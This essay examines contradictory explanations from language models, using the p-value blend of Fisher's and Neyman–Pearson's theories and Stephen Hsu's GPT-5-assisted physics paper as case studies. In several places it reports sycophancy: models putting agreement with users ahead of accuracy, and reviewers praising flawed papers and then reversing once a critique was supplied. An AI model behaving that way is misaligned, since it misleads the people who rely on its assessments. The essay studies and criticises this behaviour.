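# Incoherent explanations from language models: how contradictory ideas are combined, missed and tested for

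## What makes an explanation incoherent

A large language model is a computer program that produces text after training on a very large body of human writing. People use programs such as ChatGPT to explain what a medical result means, why a beam bends, or whether a promise is still binding. Some of these explanations combine ideas that cannot all be true. Readers may not notice because the text is fluent (it reads easily, whatever the quality of its content) and seems to be a single argument.

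A contradiction is a set of statements that cannot all be true when read in the same sense and about the same case. "The shop is open" and "the shop is shut" do not contradict each other if one is about Monday and the other about Sunday. An explanation is incoherent if its statements, or the assumptions they depend on, contain a contradiction. In most of the interesting cases, the contradiction involves an assumption, since few writers put a claim and its denial side by side.

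Explanations are often incoherent because they mix frameworks. A framework is a body of principles that people use together to explain or judge, such as Newtonian mechanics, or utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences overall. A blend is an incoherent explanation whose parts come from two theories or frameworks that conflict on the point explained. An explanation can also be incoherent without being a blend, as when a writer forgets an earlier claim and contradicts it.

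### Coherence, truth and faithfulness

An explanation can be internally consistent and still be false. "Summer comes when the Earth is closest to the Sun, because a closer fire gives more heat" contains no contradiction, but the Earth is closest to the Sun in early January, and the tilt of its axis causes the seasons.

An explanation is incoherent when one part of it rules out another. An example is "Summer comes when the Earth is closest to the Sun, which is why Australia has winter while Europe has summer." The second half is true, but if distance from the Sun caused summer, Australia and Europe would have it at the same time.

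An explanation is faithful to the extent that it describes what actually produced the model's answer. Suppose a pupil tells a model that she thinks the Earth's tilt causes the seasons, and asks whether she is right. The model agrees and explains the tilt correctly. If it would have agreed just as readily had she said that the Earth's distance from the sun causes the seasons, then her opinion produced the answer. The explanation is coherent and true, but it is unfaithful because it leaves out the influence of her opinion. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to put agreeing with or pleasing the user ahead of accuracy.

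A reader who knows the subject well enough can look for contradictions in the text alone. Checking whether an explanation is true requires comparing it with the world, and checking whether it is faithful requires testing the model, for instance by asking the pupil's question again with the other opinion in it. That test is still necessary when the model writes a chain of thought, the reasoning text that many models produce before their final answer. A chain of thought resembles a record of how the model reached its answer, but the model generates it the same way as any other text, and it can also leave out something that affected the answer.

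### Where the contradiction lies

The sentence about Australia contradicts itself within one text, but a model can also contradict itself across several answers that are each coherent when read alone. A team at Washington State University asked ChatGPT whether research hypotheses were true, ten times per hypothesis, first in 2024 and again in 2025 with ChatGPT-5 mini, according to Hoodline's *WSU study says ChatGPT flunks basic reality check* (2026). The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists are rethinking how much we can trust ChatGPT* reported that in 2025 the model answered correctly all ten times for 72.9% of the hypotheses, and that some questions drew five answers of "true" and five of "false". This figure reflects accuracy as well as self-consistency (agreement among a model's own statements), because a hypothesis that the model got wrong ten times in a row would show perfect self-consistency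 but would not count towards the 72.9%. The team measured consistency separately, at 86.8% on average.

A contradiction is harder to see when a model states a principle and later breaks it without denying it. For example, it may write that correlation does not establish cause and then, two paragraphs later, recommend a diet only because people who follow it live longer. The recommendation assumes that the diet causes people to live longer, and a reader has to identify that assumption to see the conflict.

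### Fisher's test, and Neyman and Pearson's

The best-documented blend of contradictory ideas predates language models and concerns the p-value, a number that researchers in medicine, psychology and many other fields report with their statistical tests. Hubbard and Bayarri (2003), in *Confusion Over Measures of Evidence (p's) Versus Errors (α's)*, trace the blend to two theories whose founders disagreed for decades. Textbooks later merged the theories without naming either.

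The British statistician Ronald Fisher set out the older theory in the 1920s. The researcher starts from a null hypothesis, H₀, typically that a treatment has no effect, and picks a test statistic T that grows as the data depart from what H₀ would lead one to expect. The p-value is then

p = Pr( T(X) ≥ T(x) | H₀ ),

where x stands for the data observed and X for the data that the same experiment might have produced. If p = 0.03, then a treatment with no effect would give a result at least this extreme in 3% of such experiments, provided that every other assumption of the analysis holds. Fisher read a small p as evidence against the null hypothesis, drawn from this one experiment: either something rare has happened or the hypothesis is false. A large p merely suspends judgement. He found 5% a convenient line but had no objection to 2% or 1%, and in later work, as Schneider (2014), in *Null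 hypothesis significance tests*, recounts, he wanted researchers to report the exact value and stop splitting hairs over rejection.

Starting in 1928, Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson sought a rule for deciding between a null hypothesis and a stated alternative. Before collecting data, the researcher fixes α, the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when it is true (a Type I error, or false alarm). The probability of keeping the null hypothesis when it is false is β, and the test's power, 1 − β, is its chance of detecting a real effect. The researcher then designs the experiment to make β small for the chosen α. If the test statistic lands in the rejection region, she acts as though the alternative were true, but Neyman stated explicitly that this "rejection" doesn't imply a belief that the null hypothesis is false. The error rates describe how the rule performs over many uses. The rule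 also allows no gradation. Schneider notes that with α at 5%, the researcher rejects the null hypothesis at a p-value of 4.9% and accepts it at 5.1%.

The theories conflict over what a p-value of 0.03 means for the experiment at hand. For Fisher, it measures the strength of the evidence, and 0.0003 would be much stronger evidence. For Neyman and Pearson, all that matters is that the result fell inside the 5% region, so a researcher should report 0.03 and 0.0003 the same way. Each side rejected the other's reading. Neyman and Pearson doubted that any test based on probability could by itself supply valuable evidence about a particular hypothesis. Fisher denied that a researcher working at the 5% level "allows himself to be deceived once in every twenty experiments".

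Textbooks teach Fisher's p-value together with alternative hypotheses, Type II errors and power, as if they all belonged to one theory. Gigerenzer (2004) asked one textbook author why he had mixed two theories into an "inconsistent hybrid that every decent statistician would reject".

Replication Index's *The Mythical Marriage of Fisher and Neyman-Pearson* (2025), a blog post that grew, by its author's account, out of a long discussion with ChatGPT, disputes this history. It argues that psychologists only ever used Fisher's test. They took the 5% threshold from his printed tables, seldom computed β, and treated power as advice for getting significant results. This may well be an accurate account of their practice, but their written explanations can still be incoherent, because a researcher who follows Fisher in the laboratory and then reports an error rate has combined claims from both theories.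 One reader made much the same point in a comment under the post, replying that the hybrid contains elements that neither side would accept.

### "A 3% chance that we are wrong"

The sentence "p = 0.03, so we reject at the 5% level and there is a 3% chance that we are wrong" reads as a single inference.

Its opening words are harmless, and the step to rejection can be sound too. Hubbard and Bayarri point out that "reject when p is at most 0.05" selects exactly the same results as Neyman and Pearson's rejection region, so a researcher may state the rule in terms of p. The researcher must then report 5% as the error rate, however small p turns out to be.

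The statement about a 3% chance conflicts with this in two ways. It treats p as the error rate of the test, and so it takes that rate from the data, whereas rejection "at the 5% level" requires a rate that the researcher fixed before seeing any data. One test cannot have both a false-alarm rate of 5% set beforehand and one of 3% calculated from the data afterwards. The sentence sounds fine because the contradiction is in its assumptions.

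The other fault is that the sentence reverses a conditional probability. An error rate is how often the rule rejects the null hypothesis when it is true, whereas "a 3% chance that we are wrong" is the probability that the null hypothesis is true once the rule has rejected it. *Semantic and Cognitive Tools to Aid Statistical Science* (Rafi and Greenland, 2019) calls this kind of mistake the inversion fallacy. Neither theory supplies the second probability. Fisher refused to calculate the probability of a hypothesis from data, and Neyman and Pearson held that a single experiment could not settle anything about a hypothesis's truth. A third school, Bayesian statistics, does assign probabilities to hypotheses, but it requires a starting probability, which the sentence omits.

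The 3% can be far off. Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, with power of 0.8 and a significance threshold of 0.05. They detect 80 of the 100 true effects. Of the 900 false hypotheses, 45 (5%) also pass the threshold.

| | Significant | Not significant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True effect | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| No effect | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

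So 45 of the 125 significant results are false, or 36%. *P-values* (2016) gives the general formula for this share, the false discovery rate:

false discovery rate = (1 − prevalence) × α / [ prevalence × power + (1 − prevalence) × α ],

where prevalence is the proportion of tested hypotheses that are true. With the same power and threshold, the rate would fall to 3% only if about two thirds of the hypotheses were true from the start. A researcher who announces a 3% chance of error might therefore be right by luck. Nothing in the p-value would have told her so.

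The 36% covers every result below the threshold, including very small p-values, which are rarely false alarms. Results just below the threshold are false alarms more often. Hubbard and Bayarri describe a simulation in which half of the drugs tested work, a generous assumption, yet typically about half of the results with p close to 0.05 come from drugs that do nothing. They also give a formula for the minimum chance of a false alarm at a given p-value, 1 / (1 + 1/(−e·p·ln p)). If true and false hypotheses are equally common at the outset, and some further conditions hold, this minimum is 28.9% for p = 0.05 and about 22% for p = 0.03.

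Trained people make these mistakes routinely. *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania* (McShane, Gal and Duhachek, 2025) summarises a study by Haller and Krauss in which psychologists read six false statements about a p-value of 0.01. None of the 44 students rejected all the statements, and six of the 30 lecturers and professors who taught statistics did. The error also persists in current research writing. *Statistical Significance Revisited* (2026) defines the p-value correctly and then adds that one can think of it as "the probability of erroneous rejection" of the null hypothesis. Even *P-values*, whose purpose is to separate the p-value from the false discovery rate, describes the p-value in passing as roughly the long-run Type I error rate.

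### The same blend in model answers

A few researchers have tested language models on this confusion. The closest match is *Classifying 25 Misinterpretations of Statistical Tests*, which tested six model configurations on 25 false statements about statistical inference. The models rejected most of the statements, and some made no errors when given one statement at a time. But when they correctly rejected a statement, their explanations often introduced new fallacies. One of the recurring fallacies was the "mixing of inferential logics", which is another name for the same confusion.

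Weise, Stenzhorn and Wagenpfeil (2025), in *Better ask ChatGPT?!*, tested GPT-4 and two sizes of the open model Llama 3.1 on 26 misinterpretations and found a similar gap. When the prompt explained the statistical setting, the models rejected 97% of the statements on average and gave a fully correct explanation for 85%. When it only asked "true or false", the figures fell to 73% and 54%.

The rejection rates in both studies are somewhat suspect because every statement on the lists was false, so a program that answered "false" to everything would have scored 100%. The smallest model in Weise and colleagues' test scored 100% with the better prompt but explained only 81% of the statements correctly. The explanations are therefore better evidence, although Weise and colleagues graded them for correctness, so an explanation could lose marks for a factual mistake even if it didn't contradict itself.

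McShane and colleagues tested whether models follow a statistical principle when they interpret results. They told twelve models that 52% of patients recovered on drug A and 44% on drug B, gave a p-value, and asked on which drug a new patient was more likely to recover. Every version of ChatGPT changed its pattern of answers between p = 0.049 and p = 0.051, although the two results carry practically the same evidence. Neyman and Pearson's rule does treat those values differently, but it is meant to control errors over many decisions, and the question was about what the data suggest for one patient. The researchers then added to the prompt a principle from the American Statistical Association, that conclusions should not rest only on whether a p-value passes a threshold. This did not help, and they suspect it made the answers worse. Because the experimenters supplied the principle, the result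 shows that the models failed to apply advice. A different experiment is needed to test whether models also break principles they have just stated themselves.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that the models it tested differed much more in how reliably they applied statistical reasoning than in which concepts they invoked. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026), data-analysis agents sometimes took a high p-value, such as 0.78, as a sign of strong significance. That mistake is an ordinary falsehood rather than a blend of contradictory ideas. The models that McShane's and Weise's teams named all date from early 2025 or before, and there seems to be no published test of the leading 2026 models on the Fisher–Neyman–Pearson confusion. Newer models may do better, but the confusion is certainly common in the human text from which models learn.

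### How a model produces an explanation

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) based on the text so far, then picks a likely one, appends it and repeats. The probabilities come from training on books, papers and web pages by many authors, so they also reflect human errors, as McShane and colleagues stress. On p-values, those authors include Fisher, Neyman, their critics, and textbook writers who merge Fisher's and Neyman's ideas. A clause about a 3% chance of error is a natural continuation of "p = 0.03, so we reject at the 5% level and", because many people have written something like it.

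Developers then train the model further on people's ratings or comparisons of answers, which makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. Raters who like being agreed with will reward sycophancy. Readers of fluent prose often overlook contradictions, and when raters do so, their ratings cannot discourage them.

Neither stage requires a check that all the statements in a finished answer can be true together. Models that write a chain of thought may catch some conflicts, since developers train them partly to find and correct mistakes. But whether they check, and what they check, depends on the tokens they generate. OpenAI's o3 Mini, a model of this type, still split its answers at 0.05 in McShane and colleagues' test. None of this shows that a next-word predictor must be incoherent, since a system that predicts words can write a consistent proof. *Six misconceptions about large language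 models* (Lin, 2026) lists next-token prediction among the ideas that people commonly misunderstand.

The informal essay *LLMs Don't Have a Coherent Model of the World* compares a language model to an improvising actor. It argues that the model has picked up many partial pictures of the world from different writers and switches between them as the context changes, without saying so. A commenter objected that training on approval explains many of the errors better, because it rewards a confident attempt over "I don't know". The author conceded that his account does not explain everything. Neither offered an experiment, and the two causes could easily operate together.

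Developers can also check a text for contradictions with a separate program. The standard method is natural language inference (NLI), which means deciding whether one sentence entails, contradicts or is neutral to another. A program trained for NLI should return "contradicts" for the pair "we fixed the error rate at 5% before the study" and "the study's error rate came out at 3%". The original sentence about p = 0.03 doesn't contain such a pair to compare, so someone has to write out its assumptions first.

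### Using several models on purpose

An explanation can draw on conflicting theories and still be coherent. To estimate the energy released when a uranium nucleus splits, physicists can treat the nucleus as a drop of liquid whose protons and neutrons interact strongly with their near neighbours. To explain why nuclei with 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 or 126 protons or neutrons are unusually stable, they use the shell model, in which each particle moves almost independently in its own orbit. The two models are incompatible as complete descriptions of the same particles. Physicists can use both because they apply them to different questions, know roughly where each fails, and do not assert both in answer to the same question. An explanation that said the particles move independently because they are packed together like molecules in a drop would blend the two models incoherently. Similarly, in ethics,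 a moral pluralist deliberately accepts several basic principles and needs to explain what happens when they conflict.

Conflicting theories can also be combined coherently, but only if someone changes them first. Hubbard and Bayarri favour a proposal by the statistician James Berger that defines a new quantity, the conditional error probability. It keeps the long-run meaning of Neyman and Pearson's error rates but varies with the strength of the evidence, as Fisher wanted. The usual textbook account instead keeps both old quantities and treats the p-value as either one.

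Even without such a repair, one organization can use both tests for separate purposes. A factory can apply Neyman and Pearson's rule to every batch, a use that even Fisher accepted, while its laboratory interprets the exact p-value of a one-off experiment as Fisher did. A p-value of 0.03 from the laboratory does not show how often the factory rejects good batches.

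## A published physics paper whose test measured a different property

In 2025, a chatbot's suggestion became a peer-reviewed physics paper within months, whereas textbook writers took decades to merge Fisher's test with Neyman and Pearson's. Other physicists soon argued that the paper's central test measures a different property from the one it was meant to test.

In *Relativistic Covariance and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics* (2025), Stephen Hsu, a theoretical physicist at Michigan State University, proposes a condition for deciding whether certain changes to quantum mechanics are compatible with relativity. After *Physics Letters B* accepted the paper, Hsu announced in *Theoretical Physics with Generative AI* that its main idea had come from OpenAI's GPT-5. Within days, Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London, objected. In *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence*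 (2025), he argues that the condition tests whether a theory is local, although Hsu's paper is about whether a theory can be nonlinear.

### Linearity, locality and covariance

In quantum mechanics, the state of a system, written |Ψ⟩, contains everything one can predict about it. The Schrödinger equation gives the state's change over time:

iħ d|Ψ⟩/dt = H|Ψ⟩,

where ħ is a constant of nature and H, the Hamiltonian, is an operator, a rule that turns one state into another. In the standard theory H stays the same whatever state the system is in. This makes the equation linear: if two histories each solve it, so does their sum. Faint beams of light behave similarly when they cross, each carrying on as though the other were absent.

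The theory becomes nonlinear if H depends on the state, which it can do through an expectation value ⟨O⟩, the average result of measuring a quantity O on many systems in the same state. Physicists have a reason to consider this. Kibble (1978) points out in *Relativistic Models of Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics* that many physical theories are linear, but that in every known case except quantum mechanics the linearity is only an approximation. In the 1980s the Nobel laureate Steven Weinberg worked out a nonlinear version of quantum mechanics and proposed ways to test it.

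A Hamiltonian is local if it is a sum of contributions from individual points in space, each depending only on quantities at that point. A term that multiplies a quantity in a laboratory by a quantity on Jupiter is nonlocal. Locality and linearity are independent, so a Hamiltonian can have one, both or neither.

Relativity also requires a theory to be relativistically covariant, meaning that its laws take the same form for observers who move relative to each other. Such observers disagree about which distant events happen at the same time, so they slice spacetime into successive moments differently. A covariant theory's predictions therefore cannot depend on the slicing. Physicists call a slicing a foliation, and this requirement foliation independence. Causality, the requirement that no influence travels faster than light, usually accompanies covariance but is separate from it. Two points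 in spacetime are spacelike separated if not even light could get from one to the other.

### The condition that GPT-5 proposed

Hsu had been testing language models on his own old papers. One of these, Ho and Hsu's *Locality and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics* (2014), argues that nonlinear changes to quantum mechanics almost instantly entangle systems that are far apart. Entangled systems have a joint state that cannot be split into a separate state for each system.

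In a podcast episode about the work, Hsu recalls asking GPT-5 to compare older studies of nonlinear quantum mechanics with treatments based on quantum field theory, which describes particles through fields that fill all of space. GPT-5 summarised his paper correctly, then offered to sketch a calculation showing why a nonlinear Hamiltonian that acts locally "cannot remain foliation independent". The calculation would use Sin-Itiro Tomonaga and Julian Schwinger's mid-twentieth-century formulation of field theory, which works on slices of any shape. Hsu told it to go ahead.

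In this formulation one can push a slice slightly forward in time at a single point x and leave the rest of it alone. The state then changes according to

iħ δ|Ψ⟩/δσ(x) = ( H(x) + N_x[Ψ] ) |Ψ⟩,

where δ/δσ(x) stands for the push at x, H(x) is the ordinary Hamiltonian's contribution at that point, and N_x[Ψ] is the added nonlinear term, which depends on the state. If x and y are spacelike separated, then pushing at x and afterwards at y must give the same result as pushing in the reverse order. In symbols,

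[δ/δσ(x), δ/δσ(y)] |Ψ⟩ = 0,

where [A, B] is the commutator, AB − BA.

Without the nonlinear term, this reduces to [H(x), H(y)] = 0. Quantum field theory normally guarantees that through microcausality, the rule that the operators for measurable quantities at spacelike separated points have zero commutators. With the nonlinear term, the requirement becomes

[H(x), N_y] + [N_x, H(y)] + [N_x, N_y] + iħ(δ_yN_x − δ_xN_y) = 0.

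δ_yN_x is the change in the nonlinear term at x when someone pushes the slice at y. It appears because N depends on the state, which the push changes. Hsu says that GPT-5 generated this equation and that he checked it. Oppenheim's objection is not about the algebra.

### Three pairs of Hamiltonians

Hsu applied the condition to three nonlinear theories. Oppenheim paired each with a linear theory of the same form, in which an operator replaces the expectation value. O and P stand for any local quantities.

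| How the points are connected | Linear theory | Nonlinear theory | Local? | Meets the condition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each point on its own | ∫ O(x) | ∫ ⟨O(x)⟩ O(x) | Yes | Both do |
| Pairs of points, instantly | ∫∫ O(y) P(x) | ∫∫ ⟨O(y)⟩ P(x) | No | Neither does |
| Pairs of points, with a delay | ∫∫ G(x,y) O(y) P(x) | ∫∫ G(x,y) ⟨O(y)⟩ P(x) | No | Neither does |

The nonlinear theory in the top row is of Weinberg's type. David Kaplan and Surjeet Rajendran designed the one in the bottom row to respect causality. Its factor G(x,y) is zero unless an influence from y could have reached x without travelling faster than light.

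Within each row, the linear and nonlinear theories give the same result. The result depends only on whether the theory is local, so someone who applied the condition without knowing its purpose would conclude that it was a test of locality.

In *AI's First Physics Paper*, Nirmalya Kajuri, another physicist, adds a qualification in Hsu's favour: the linear and nonlinear theories in the lower rows fail for different reasons. In the linear theories, the operators spread over two points, so the commutators are not zero. In the nonlinear ones, each operator belongs to a single point and the commutators vanish, but the factor ⟨O(y)⟩ depends on what is happening elsewhere, so the δN terms survive. Those terms are the new part of the equation, and they detect a nonlocality that the older condition would miss. Kajuri thinks the failure of the Kaplan–Rajendran theory may be the most important result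 in Hsu's paper, since he knew of no published proof that the theory breaks causality. But his distinction does not help with Weinberg's theory, which is local in both senses and meets the condition.

### Two entangled spins

Nicolas Gisin in 1990 and Joseph Polchinski in 1991 had already shown that Weinberg's theory is flawed because it would let people send signals faster than light. Oppenheim restates their argument with two spins, the simplest quantum systems. Measuring a spin along any direction gives +1 (up) or −1 (down).

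Alice and Bob are far apart, and each holds one spin of an entangled pair in the state (|↑↓⟩ − |↓↑⟩)/√2. If they measure along the same direction, they always get opposite results. Bob's Hamiltonian contains a local term of Weinberg's type,

H_B = λ⟨Z⟩Z,

where Z is his own spin along the z direction and λ sets the strength of the term. Before anyone measures, ⟨Z⟩ is 0 and the term vanishes. If Alice measures along z and gets "up", Bob's spin is now "down", ⟨Z⟩ is −1, and his Hamiltonian is no longer zero. Alice has changed it instantly from a distance.

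But she cannot choose her result, so she can send a message only if her choice of what to measure changes Bob's average results. Oppenheim does not calculate this average, but it follows from his set-up in a few lines.

Suppose Alice measures along a direction at an angle θ to z, tilted towards x. Bob's spin then points either along that direction or exactly opposite to it, with equal probability. One can draw a spin as an arrow of length 1 whose coordinates are its expectation values along x, y and z. Bob's two possible arrows are

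(sin θ, 0, cos θ) and (−sin θ, 0, −cos θ).

A term cZ in the Hamiltonian turns an arrow around the z axis, by an angle of 2ct after a time t, in units where ħ = 1. In Weinberg's theory c is λ⟨Z⟩, which equals λ cos θ for one arrow and −λ cos θ for the other. The arrows therefore turn in opposite directions, each by φ = 2λt·cos θ. Turning around the z axis leaves ⟨Z⟩ unchanged, so the speed stays constant. At time t the arrows are

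(sin θ cos φ, sin θ sin φ, cos θ) and (−sin θ cos φ, sin θ sin φ, −cos θ).

On average the x and z coordinates cancel, but the y coordinates are equal. Bob's average along y is therefore

sin θ · sin φ.

If Alice measures along z instead, θ is 0 and so is Bob's average. If she measures at 45° and Bob waits until φ reaches 90°, his average is 0.71, so he gets +1 in about 85% of his measurements rather than 50%. With many shared pairs, Alice can measure along z for "no" and at 45° for "yes", and Bob can tell her answer from his average. His waiting time depends on λ and not on the distance between them, so if they are far enough apart, the message travels faster than light.

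In a linear theory, c would be the same number for both arrows. They would turn together, remain opposite and always average to zero, so Alice could not send Bob a signal. Bob's average arrow starts at zero whatever Alice measures, and in standard quantum mechanics this average (which physicists write as a density matrix) determines all his later statistics. In Weinberg's theory it does not, and Oppenheim regards that as an even deeper problem than the signalling.

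Bob's term contains only his own spin, so it is local. The signal requires nonlinearity, entanglement and a measurement by Alice. Hsu's condition only compares two orders of pushing a slice forward and does not involve measurements.

The argument assumes that Alice's measurement instantly gives Bob's spin a definite direction, which physicists call collapse. It may not apply to a nonlinear theory that treats measurement differently. Kajuri notes that Kaplan and Rajendran drop collapse for this reason, although Oppenheim thinks the argument still applies to their theory. *Spacetime Quasicrystals and Computational Complexity Theory in the Road Towards Quantum Gravity* (2026) lists Weinberg's theory among those that permit faster-than-light signals, but also mentions work suggesting that a localised form of collapse could prevent them.

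### Where the incoherence lies

Hsu presents his condition as a way to determine when nonlinear additions violate relativistic covariance. But a nonlinear theory can meet the condition and still be incompatible with relativity, on the usual account of measurement. Whether this is a contradiction depends on how much he claims for the condition.

In the paper he calls it necessary, and in the podcast he says it is "necessary but not sufficient". Every acceptable theory must then meet it, but a theory that meets it may still be unacceptable. If he claimed only that, there would be no contradiction.

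But the abstract of Hsu's paper states that nonlinear modifications violate the condition, with no exception for local ones. GPT-5 promised the same in its original offer. The paper's own calculation for Weinberg's local term gives the opposite result, because every part of the condition is zero if microcausality holds. To reconcile the two, Hsu argues that microcausality breaks down in a nonlinear theory. If that argument fails, the abstract and the calculation cannot both be right.

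Hsu's main argument for the step is that in a linear theory, one fixed transformation carries all the operators forward in time, which preserves their commutators. In a nonlinear theory the transformation depends on the state, so the commutators may not stay zero. Kajuri observes that this shows only that microcausality might fail, and he suspects that it survives for local terms. Oppenheim calls the step unwarranted, and even Hsu is more cautious in the podcast, where he calls microcausality in such theories "questionable".

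In February 2026 Lajos Diósi, of the Wigner Research Center for Physics in Budapest, argued in *Comment on "Relativistic covariance and nonlinear quantum mechanics"* that the step is false, and offered a proof that a local nonlinear term leaves the condition satisfied. Hsu had also relied on his earlier result with Ho about instant entanglement, but Diósi replied that the nonlinearity in that work was nonlocal. A local nonlinearity does not create entanglement, and Gisin's argument begins with systems that are already entangled. Diósi added that semiclassical gravity, which combines quantum matter with classical gravity, has an equation of this nonlinear kind and could not be covariant if Hsu were right.

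Hsu's argument against Weinberg's theory fails on both Diósi's view and Oppenheim's, but the two disagree about whether the condition gives the right answer for that theory. Oppenheim holds that the theory violates the symmetry of relativity, so the condition gives the wrong answer. Diósi holds that the theory loses causality but keeps covariance, so the condition gives the right answer and Hsu was wrong to overrule it. They seem to disagree because they count different things as part of the theory. Diósi's proof concerns how the state evolves between measurements, whereas Oppenheim's example includes a measurement.

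Oppenheim's objection is that Hsu and GPT-5 answered a different question from the one they asked. They set out to learn whether a nonlinear theory can respect relativity, but the condition they derived mostly shows whether a theory is local. Such an answer can be coherent and even true. The explanation becomes incoherent only when it presents that answer as an answer to the original question.

Diósi also alleges an error that is closer to a blend. Physicists can let the state change over time and keep the operators fixed (the Schrödinger picture), or keep the state fixed and let the operators change (the Heisenberg picture). Both give the same predictions, but they differ in what changes, so a calculation can't simply use both at once. Diósi argues that Hsu's paper applies the same full evolution to the state and to the operators. With the textbook formula for the operators, which Hsu uses,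 that would count the change twice. Diósi considers the formula a mistake and reverses it, which makes the two changes cancel, so every expectation value stays at its starting value. Both results are wrong, and Diósi recommends using the interaction picture, which divides the evolution between the state and the operators.

Kajuri also objects to the paper on grounds of truth rather than coherence. In 1999 Charles Torre and Madhavan Varadarajan showed that evolving even the simplest quantum field between arbitrary slices generally fails in more than two dimensions, so the equation Hsu started from may not be well defined. Hsu answered that their result concerns the accumulated effect of many pushes and does not affect the individual small pushes. Kajuri asked Varadarajan, who replied that the small pushes are ill-defined too. Hsu then cautiously suggested that a version of the condition might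 still hold if one ignored very short distances, which Kajuri thought "not implausible".

### How the checks missed the flaw

Hsu checked GPT-5's work with a "generate and verify" method, which gives one model's output to another copy of it or to a different model. A short prompt tells the verifier to act as a world-class theoretical physicist and check every equation and reasoning step for errors. The cycle then repeats. He used GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen-Max throughout, and The Decoder's *Physicist Steve Hsu publishes research built around a core idea* reports that he added DeepSeek V3.1 and Grok-4 for the final rounds. Hsu treats eventual agreement among the models as moderate evidence that a result is correct and continued disagreement as a strong warning.

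The method caught errors. The calculation for the Kaplan–Rajendran theory depends on how the pasts of two points overlap, and Gemini and Qwen-Max at first got this geometry wrong but later agreed with GPT-5's version. The models also suggested using theorems from axiomatic quantum field theory, which derives results from a few strict assumptions. The verifying models never agreed on this. Hsu studied the subject himself and concluded that the suggestion was wrong, because a nonlinear theory probably breaks those assumptions. Following it would have been a clear case of a blend, because he would have used one framework to prove things about a theory that contradicts it.

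Oppenheim's objection is harder to find in this way. A model that checks the paper line by line, as the prompt asks, may find no error in any equation, because the fault lies in how the final condition relates to the question. The verifying models might have done better if Hsu had asked them which theories already known to be faulty would meet the condition. Their agreement gave him confidence in the calculation. At the end he consulted Co-Scientist, a Google DeepMind research system, and its report was also favourable.

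Peer review did not stop the paper either. Hsu says the referee asked him to test the Kaplan–Rajendran theory, which he did with GPT-5's help, and he mentions no objection about locality. The referee did not know where the main idea had come from. Hsu later said that GPT-5 supplied it, and he confirms in a podcast episode from the summer of 2026 that he revealed this only after the journal had accepted the paper. His statement is hard to reconcile with the paper's acknowledgements, where he writes that he used AI models "primarily to check results, format latex, and explore related work". Disclosure might have made the referee more suspicious, but the locality objection would apply even if Hsu had thought of the condition himself.

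Oppenheim missed the flaw at first too. In the original version of his blog post *We are in the era of Science Slop* (2025), he complained only that the paper was unnecessary, because Gisin and Polchinski had settled the matter 35 years earlier. He added the more serious criticism on 7 December 2025. The corrected post still includes his statement that he has no reason to believe the paper is wrong, close to the new passages explaining why it is. People can evidently make a text incoherent without using a model, by changing part of an argument and not rereading the whole.

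Oppenheim also asked three leading models of the time, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to review the paper. He reports that none of them found the error until he pointed it out. Gemini called the paper a breakthrough, then changed its verdict as soon as he mentioned the earlier work. GPT-5.1 did better, noting unprompted that the paper contributed nothing new, but it also missed the mismatch between the condition and the theories.

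These trials were informal. Oppenheim gives neither his full prompts nor the number of attempts, and developers have since released stronger models. The models' failure to find the flaw is better evidence than their later agreement, because a sycophantic model might accept a mistaken objection from an insistent user as readily as a correct one. Testing this would require presenting a false objection to the same paper with equal confidence. Oppenheim describes a similar experience with a paper by Aziz and Howl in *Nature*. Models praised it and could not find its errors even when he told them it contained at least two, but they agreed it was fatally flawed once he supplied the critique he had co-written.

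### The replies

Oppenheim uses "science slop" to mean work that looks correct and competent but isn't, and that does not advance anyone's understanding. He worries that such papers will bury good ones, though he also writes that he finds the models' progress exciting. Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, was harsher, calling the paper nonsense in his blog post *Theoretical Physics Slop* and predicting a flood of similar work. A commenter signing as "Sabine", who had not read the paper closely, thought "nonsense" was too harsh and not what Oppenheim had meant. Kajuri compared GPT-5 to a promising graduate student who had a neat idea but did not know the literature well enough.

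Hsu replied in the comments on the blog post, asking whether Oppenheim thought the Kaplan–Rajendran theory escapes the Gisin–Polchinski argument, as Kaplan and Rajendran believe. If it does, the new condition rules out a theory that the old argument cannot. This is a reasonable defence of the condition, though not of the abstract's broader claim. Hsu also pointed out that physicists are still proposing nonlinear theories, and that proofs ruling out a whole class of theories are notoriously hard to produce.

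In the summer of 2026 Hsu still thought the paper was "all correct", and he attributed much of the hostility to people's dislike of AI-generated work. That dislike may well explain some of the reaction online, but it does not explain Diósi's comment, which deals only with the physics and never mentions AI.

### A formula that physicists could check

Physicists responded much more favourably to another result to which a model contributed heavily. In February 2026 OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026) announced a preprint by four physicists and an OpenAI representative. It concerns gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and their amplitudes, the quantities physicists use to calculate how likely particles are to interact in a given way. The preprint shows that one kind of gluon amplitude can be nonzero in the simplest approximation, contrary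 to a standard argument that it must be zero.

The two claims are compatible because they cover different cases. The standard argument assumes that the gluons' momenta have no special alignment, while the new result applies only when they are aligned in a particular way. The paper states this restriction explicitly.

The physicists had worked out the amplitudes for up to six gluons by hand, and the expressions were very long. GPT-5.2 Pro simplified them, spotted a pattern and proposed a formula for any number of gluons. An internal version of the model then worked for about 12 hours, arrived at the same formula and produced a proof. One of the physicists, Andrew Strominger, had been stuck on the problem, according to the Harvard Gazette (2026).

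The formula then passed two tests that did not come from the model. It satisfies the Berends–Giele recursion relation, a standard method for building amplitudes for many particles from those for fewer, and a theorem about what happens when one particle's energy becomes very small. Nathaniel Craig, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, called the preprint "journal-level research", and Nima Arkani-Hamed of the Institute for Advanced Study welcomed the simplicity of its formulas. OpenAI published these comments and has an interest in the result, but any specialist can repeat the tests.

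Some researchers go further and rewrite whatever a model produces. In *Perfect non-local quantum computation is impossible* (2026), AI agents contributed the final proofs, and the authors report checking, simplifying and rewriting all of them. Rewriting a proof requires working out what it establishes, a question that Hsu's verification prompt left out.

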